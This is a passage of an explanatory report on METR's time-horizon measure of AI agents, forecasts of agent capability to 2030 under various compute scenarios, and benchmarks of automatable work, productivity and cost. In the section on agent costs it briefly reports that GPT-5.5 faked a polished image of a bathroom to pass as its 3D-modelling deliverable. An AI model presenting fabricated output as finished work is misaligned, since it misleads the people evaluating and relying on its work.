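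METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks under the same instructions as the agents. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each agent then tries every task several times, a program grades the results, and METR fits a logistic curve to them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.86, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

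A time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long agents take to do them. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Each task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

The people METR times are new to the project, so they take longer on each task than an insider would. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

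### From one hour to 27 hours

METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January and re-tested 14 models. The first five rows below use the new estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
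|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | – |
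| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could complete tasks about two seconds long. Growth has been faster in recent years. On the enlarged set of tasks, the horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between these two estimates.

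Comparing individual rows of the table gives less consistent growth rates. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the 27-hour figure, the horizon doubled about every 4.3 months. From Mythos Preview to the 27-hour figure, it rose only 1.7-fold in seven months, but those two measurements aren't comparable enough to show a change of pace. METR had already warned that its earlier tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks.

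The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong analysis, allowed for errors in the human task times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. Changing the tasks affects the growth rate more, and the enlarged task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

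### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To find an agent's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended, and the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

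Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. It pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for the month this would take.

Forecasters can easily read too much into a single noisy result. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original forecast.

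METR has since added longer tasks, which should help with the upper limit. But Nguyen and Fithian caution that the time a task takes people may not track its difficulty for AI in the same way on new, longer tasks. They found that it already fails to for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which are all about equally hard for AI models. A model that goes from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

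High reliability is even harder to measure. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. By a rough calculation, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes if its failure rate were constant, or about 8 minutes if its success followed the logistic curve with a slope of 0.86.

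The tasks are also less messy than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2, and none scored above 8. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. This gives some reassurance that the trend holds for messier tasks, but only within the narrow range tested.

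OpenAI's records show that agents' success on real research varies widely by task. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam updates his earlier comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's research and adds Google's, where agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes. He now estimates that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks agents can complete, giving figures 33 times the real length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Part of this gap probably arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and company researchers know their own code while METR's contractors don't. A 5- to 18-fold difference in speed would explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

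Models are also weak at tasks that require judgment. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on work that is hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of how good they are at it.

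### Did capable agents arrive suddenly?

On METR's measure, the rise looks mostly gradual. An agent's horizon has to grow 25-fold for its success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 20% to 80%, assuming the slope of 0.86 used above. That takes about 17 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and almost three years at the older doubling time of seven months.

The change can still feel sudden to someone who uses agents for one kind of work. A model tends to solve a given task either every time or never, so a new release can reliably do a task that the previous one couldn't do at all. Seventeen months is also a short time for a company to reorganize its work.

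The arrival of reasoning models is the clearest candidate for a jump. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, in line with the separate trends that Epoch AI found for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Nguyen and Fithian's result makes that jump less impressive, because most of it fell in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Their estimate of the models' underlying ability, which they did not convert into human time, rose almost exactly as METR's chart does.

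Pretraining probably explains much of the early growth in time horizon. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the horizon rose about 120-fold, from two seconds to four minutes, while OpenAI was mainly training larger models on more data. It then rose another 90-fold by GPT-5.2, to about six hours. Since pretraining loss barely changed over that period, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better scaffolds must account for most of the later growth.

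Scaffolds seem to explain little of the difference between recent models, at least on METR's tasks. METR moved its tests to different evaluation software, which also changed the scaffold. On the enlarged set of tasks, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 minutes with the old and 57 with the new. However, both versions gave the models suitable tools, and a model without any could hardly attempt most of the tasks. The comparison also doesn't show how much a scaffold built for one company's code and documents would add.

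Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so better pretraining and more RL probably both contributed to the longer horizons of the company's more recent agents. No public experiment has varied the two separately in a frontier agent.

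## What do the trends predict for agents in 2030, and what if compute growth slows?

If past trends continue, the best AI agents in December 2030 will have a time horizon of 1.7 to 170 working years, depending on which past growth rate holds. If compute growth slows sharply, the horizon could be as short as two working months. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI's help with research can make up for slower compute growth, and whether that help will carry over to other kinds of work.

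### Extending the trend to 2030

Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. December 2030 is 49 months later. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would double seven times by then, reaching about 3,500 hours (27 × 2^7). If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would double 13.6 times. The table counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

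| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Horizon in December 2030 | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019–2025 | 3,500 hours | 1.7 |
| 4.3 months | Models released since 2023 | 72,000 hours | 36 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 338,000 hours | 170 |

The horizons at an 80% success rate would be about a fifth as long, if success falls with task length along a logistic curve with a slope of 0.86.

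The growth rate affects milestone dates far more than the starting point does. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move any milestone by about four months at the fastest growth rate and eight at the slowest. METR may have underestimated the growth rate itself if it hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, because they would have finished sooner than typical professionals.

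The growth rate has already changed several times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The faster recent pace also appears outside METR's benchmark. OpenAI estimated that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. With the same slope of 0.86, those gains correspond to a doubling time of 3.3 to 4 months.

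This comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI's staff may have become better at choosing tasks that suit agents. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. The length of task agents complete reliably may therefore be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon.

The calculation includes no cause of the growth, so it can't show when the growth would stop, and neither end of the range is a forecast. Horizons this long are also hard to interpret. A horizon of 3,500 hours would mean that an agent has an even chance of finishing a software project that would take one programmer almost two years. Nobody could time a person on a task of 170 working years. Companies divide work of that size among many people, so much of it is a collection of shorter tasks. An agent with such a horizon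 would have to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them almost indefinitely. The length of a task would hardly limit it, though it could still fail at short tasks that require a skill it lacks.

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher whose January forecast proved close, revised it in March to a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. She warned that at such lengths "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down", according to AI Productivity. A company can split a month-long project among several agents, so it may be able to automate the project before any single agent has a month-long horizon.

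Long projects also differ from METR's tasks in kind. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes or require careful use of limited resources, and never involve other agents. A two-year project usually does all three, so METR's tests become a weaker guide as the trend extends to longer projects.

### Why horizon growth might follow compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer an explanation of the trend that can be used to study a slowdown. They start with two formulas:

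Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second formula describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better.

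The link between compute and the horizon follows in three steps:

1. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so the horizon grows at γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
2. Dividing the second formula by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A grows too slowly, this fraction rises and A speeds up. If A grows too fast, the fraction falls and A slows down. The growth rate of A therefore settles at (λ/β) × growth of E.
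3. If developers keep dividing their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. The horizon then grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon, and its doubling time would go from seven months to 14. These are logarithmic rates, so a fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving.

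In this theory, a compute slowdown slows AI progress in two ways, because developers have less compute for training and also run fewer of the experiments that improve algorithms. The paper uses an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so almost half of the lost progress comes from slower algorithmic improvement. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms will keep improving at a fixed rate would miss that part of the slowdown.

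To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, and ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for models trained on too little data for their size. But the line flattened slightly at the top, and two families of open models are a small sample. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

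The same slope implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. This figure includes progress after pretraining, unlike the similar 2024 estimate for pretraining.

### How long would a slowdown delay agents?

For their main scenario, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown delays a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) from 2029 to 2033 at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

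Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require happens after the slowdown begins. The delays could be longer still if γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening suggests. A one-week horizon would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

Agents are already ahead of these dates. A one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, so it would arrive in mid-2028 even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The paper's proportional relationship can still be applied to newer data, and the next table does this for the low, middle and high compute paths to 2030, starting from 27 hours. The third column uses the paper's constants. The fourth assumes that the recent doubling time of 3.6 months resulted from R&D compute growing fivefold a year.

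| Path | Yearly growth in compute | Horizon in December 2030, paper's constants | Horizon in December 2030, recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2× | 330 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Middle | 3× | 1,400 hours | 17,000 hours |
| High | 4× | 4,100 hours | 91,000 hours |

On any path, the choice of constants changes the result by a factor of 5 to 23. The low path at the recent pace gives a slightly longer horizon than the middle path with the paper's constants. A forecaster therefore needs to know why horizons have recently grown faster, as well as how much compute developers will have.

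### Does AI's help with research break the link?

The theory doesn't include research labour, so AI that does research can't speed up progress in the theory. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI improves algorithms ever faster without more compute. They also tried a version that includes human staff, in which halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

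The strict version fits 2026 poorly. With the paper's constants, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require R&D compute to grow almost 14-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, their compute grows about 4- to 5.4-fold, which would explain a doubling time of 5.6 to 6.7 months. Something besides compute growth has therefore shortened the doubling time. Reasoning training probably contributed, since horizons began to grow faster before AI could help much with research. METR attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help.

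Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI's help is so important, although he had earlier largely confirmed METR's findings. He points to experimental compute, which METR did not rule out as a cause. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress 1.24-fold, with no change in AI's help. Anthropic would also have had good reason to run more experiments, because more productive researchers have more ideas to test. If he is right, Whitfill and colleagues' theory holds up better than METR's conclusion suggests, because experimental compute drives algorithmic progress in that theory.

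Tadepalli also argues that AI speeds up researchers less than he had assumed. His earlier calculation used a sevenfold speed-up per researcher, well below the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff reported. But he now points out that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best models. In a survey by OpenAI, the typical researcher would rather give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, than go three months without the best coding agents. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3-fold for researchers and only 1.10- to 1.12-fold for overall progress, though he thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. The survey covers a different company from METR's assessment, but asking people what they would give up is probably a better guide than asking how many times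 faster they work.

The version of the theory that includes labour can also count work done by AI. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and staff 1.6-fold, the horizon doubles about every eight months under the paper's constants. If AI made effective research labour grow tenfold a year, the horizon would double every 5.3 months, and halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by 29%. AI labour would therefore reduce the effect of a compute slowdown but not eliminate it. This may be optimistic, because the calculation assumes that labour can partly replace experiments and ignores the chips needed to run AI researchers.

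### How have published forecasts fared?

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (September 2025, commissioned by Google DeepMind) treats growing compute as the main driver of AI progress and projects training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. It extends benchmark trends to predict that by then AI will write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer difficult questions about biology experiments.

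Investment and compute have broadly kept to this path, but the forecast underestimated progress in mathematics. Within about a year, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the hardest part of FrontierMath, one of the forecast's benchmarks. Epoch AI saw no particular reason to expect algorithmic progress to accelerate, but METR's findings at Anthropic now call that view into question. It is too early to judge Epoch AI's prediction that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from AI tools.

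*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a different driver. In it, AI learns to automate coding and then AI research in 2027, and its own improvements lead to superintelligence later that year. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the scenario's timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. The authors have since changed their own forecasts in both directions, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, record:

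| Date of forecast | Milestone | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | Late 2027 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Early 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers (Kokotajlo's median) | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers (all authors) | Likely in 2027 |

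The milestones differ, so the rows don't form a single series. In August 2026, the authors judged that real progress was roughly 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. They shortened their forecasts in November, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. If so, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

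Lifland and colleagues made forecasts using several methods. They extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs and got late 2027 for an AI that can replace its researchers. When they instead extended staff estimates of their own productivity, they got mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main forecasting model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

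These results are less independent than they seem, because most of the methods depend on data from the same company. The filtered result is especially fragile. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. The filter therefore keeps only the model's most extreme runs, and its result is useful only if METR's estimate is right and the rest of the model still works in those runs. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

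Other forecasts have missed in both directions:

- Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that larger RL runs could produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. It took until about February 2026. He then expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.
- *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a large share of compute. By November 2026 the pace was still about tenfold.
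- Cotra's January forecast held up better than her revision. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives its range as 15 to 40 hours, between her 20th and 80th percentiles. The November result fell well inside that range, while more than 100 hours now looks too high.
- Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. With only weeks left, AI mostly still assists Anthropic's researchers, so the company's prediction looks likely to fail.

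Company leaders have also shortened their forecasts, usually without a model that others can test. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in autumn 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost all cognitive tasks better than people, might arrive in as little as ten years. By June 2026 he thought it was "only a few years out", according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*.

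Critics of the shortest forecasts accept that AI is speeding up research but expect obstacles later. Tadepalli argues that an AI able to replace AI researchers might still lack the data to master other fields, and METR's assessment contains no evidence on that step. He also thinks Google DeepMind's return to the frontier in late 2026 counts against the idea that the company with the best internal AI will pull steadily ahead. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* adds that work that can't be done in parallel could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers.

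In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz falls between the two camps: he puts the chance of an AI that can replace AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years, not a few months.

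## How much work could AI automate by 2030?

A rough calculation suggests that AI could automate about 1% to 23% of the world's paid work by 2030. The range is wide because AI takes over a task only when four conditions hold. It has to do the task in a test, do it to a professional's standard and do it more cheaply than a person, and then an employer has to reorganise the work around it. The best models often match professionals on short, well-defined tasks but still fail most larger projects. There is much less evidence on cost and adoption than on ability.

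### Tests on real work

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, other experts did them, and a third group compared the experts' work with the AI's without knowing which was which, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote for a client. The share of comparisons that OpenAI's models won rose from roughly 10% to 35% in the year to autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%, Brand and Burnham report.

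The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses 240 real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring in 3D or animating an advertisement. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the original freelancer's. When the index was new, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

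*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the broadest test. It covers more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, all chosen because a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. Workers with relevant experience rated answers from 41 models on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means that a manager could use the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers met that standard, 50% matched an average worker and 27% were better. Success rates ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based parts of installation and repair jobs.

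Epoch AI tested models on its own work, starting with 11 tasks, and held them to a higher standard, the one it expects of its employees. In the November round, no model met that standard on any task. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

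| Test | Usual time for a person | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| MIT FutureTech | 1–10 hours | A manager could use the answer without edits | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (late 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Work at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
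| Epoch AI's own tasks | – | Work meets the standard for employees | No task (November 2026) |

### Why the scores differ

Part of the gap comes from graders giving partial credit for incomplete work. A model can earn 65% of the points on every task and still finish none of them properly. The Decoder reports that on another office-work benchmark, at least one model scored 50% or more on 60 of the 91 tasks, but the best model fully solved only 3%. Strong models met the obvious requirements and missed details that a person would find by comparing several sources. An employer who has to find and fix those details saves much less time than the partial score suggests.

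GDPval and the MIT study also put everything relevant in the prompt or the attached files, while in most offices finding that information is part of the job. One Epoch AI researcher went through a year's emails and asked why AI hadn't answered them. Often, better writing or reasoning would not have helped, because the model would not have known what the researcher and the other person had discussed before, or whether the researcher wanted the job on offer.

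Scores on the Remote Labor Index are low for a different reason. Its projects mostly require images, video or 3D models, which language models handle less well than text. Brand and Burnham also cite the projects' length, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on longer projects. AI still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but it can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours.

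Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern in text-based work. When tasks took people ten times as long, AI's success rate fell only from 60% to about 53%. With the slope they calculated from METR's software tasks, it would have fallen to about 34%. They found that errors in the task times could explain the difference only if the typical error were more than fivefold. If task length is a poor guide to difficulty outside software, forecasters can't convert a time horizon into the share of jobs AI could automate.

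In the MIT data, larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. This suggests that in ordinary office work, scaling up a model seems to have helped less with long tasks than better training methods did. But model size is only a rough measure of training compute, because developers can also train a small model for longer.

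### Projecting the MIT results

The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. An earlier version of the study, with about 17,000 ratings, projected success rates of 80–95% by 2029, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The July 2026 version, with more than 60,000 ratings, projects 88–97% by 2030, or 85–96% if the work must be as good as an average worker's.

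Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because growth in compute may slow, but it may also be too low. The odds of success (successes per failure) rose about 1.6-fold in 15 months in their data, compared with about sevenfold in eight months on the Remote Labor Index. Some of that larger jump came from better test conditions, including more time and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. But the MIT study tested only written answers of up to 700 words, so it couldn't measure how much models had improved at using software. Its data also don't include models from 2026.

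A 95% success rate on the study's tasks would not mean that AI could do 95% of the work. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading the results that way because the study supplied complete information, which real workplaces often lack. The tasks also exclude physical work and work that requires repeated conversations with other people.

### Does AI make people more productive?

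AI can benefit a company long before it automates a job, if it makes staff faster. METR tested this in early 2025 by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen themselves. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had believed AI was making them faster.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

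METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large speedup if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but a trial without the tenth task would measure no effect. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

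Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but depend on people's judgement. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. People can spend the time they save on things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered.

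These estimates are probably still too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The trials and the survey suggest that AI was helping many programmers by early 2026, but nobody has measured the size of the gain well.

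### When is an agent cheaper than a person?

An agent that usually fails can still save money if each attempt is cheap enough. Suppose a client gives every project to an agent first and hires a freelancer when the result isn't good enough. This saves money if

success rate × freelancer's price > cost of an attempt, including checking

Projects in the Remote Labor Index cost the original clients about $600 on average. The Center for AI Safety capped Claude Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If a client tried the agent first and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, an agent that used the full $150 would have to succeed 25% of the time to break even. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, so the client would pay about $655 per project, more than hiring a freelancer from the start. Claude Opus 4.8 had a $50 limit, which lowers the threshold to 8.3%, the same as its success rate. Agents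 often spent less than the limit, so the real thresholds are somewhat lower.

Counting the client's time to check the work changes the result more. If each attempt takes an hour worth $60 to check, Fable 5's threshold rises from 25% to 35%. AI can't yet do the checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human evaluators on older models but overestimated the success rates of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the actual 3D model to notice that it was crude.

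The cost of the agent itself should soon matter less. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, Fable 5's $150 attempt would cost about $12 a year later. Even with $60 of checking, the threshold would then be 12%, below the success rate Fable 5 has already reached. Prices for the newest models don't necessarily fall, but they vary widely. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

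METR proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon for open-ended work, which someone can always improve by spending more. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. METR tested this on NanoGPT, whose training time volunteers have cut from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The human cost of roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup assumes 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, based partly on interviews with two leading contributors.

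METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. People would need to spend about $3,750 to achieve a 1.5% gain, so an agent that stops improving at 1.5% can't have a horizon longer than that amount, however cheap its first improvements were.

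These horizons are tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that went into the project. But they describe agents working alone on one unusually well-explored problem, and METR didn't test the models released since Opus 4.8. A person who used an agent for the cheap improvements and then took over could do better than either working alone.

### How many agents could the world's chips run?

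If agents become cheaper than people in many jobs, the supply of chips could limit how many of them can work at once. A simple formula gives a rough number:

agents = (chips × share for agents × chip speed × utilisation) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

The bottom of the fraction is the compute one agent needs each second, since generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. The estimate below assumes that:

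1. Half of all AI chips run agents, and the rest do training, experiments and other work.
2. Each H100-equivalent can perform 10^15 operations a second but reaches only 10% of that, because chips that generate text spend most of their time waiting for memory.
3. Each agent generates 100 tokens a second.
4. The model uses either 200 billion or 2 trillion parameters on each token. Developers of the leading models don't disclose the real number.

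| Stock of chips (H100-equivalents) | Agents, 200 billion active parameters | Agents, 2 trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 25 million | 2.5 million |
| 180 million (end of 2029, sales grow 1.5-fold a year) | 225 million | 23 million |
| 870 million (end of 2029, sales grow 2.5-fold a year) | 1.1 billion | 110 million |

Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so 25 million of them put in as many hours as 105 million people with 40-hour jobs. But an hour of an agent's work can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, and harder tasks may need more tokens. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the hardware for one agent would cost $0.80 an hour with the smaller model and $8 with the larger one.

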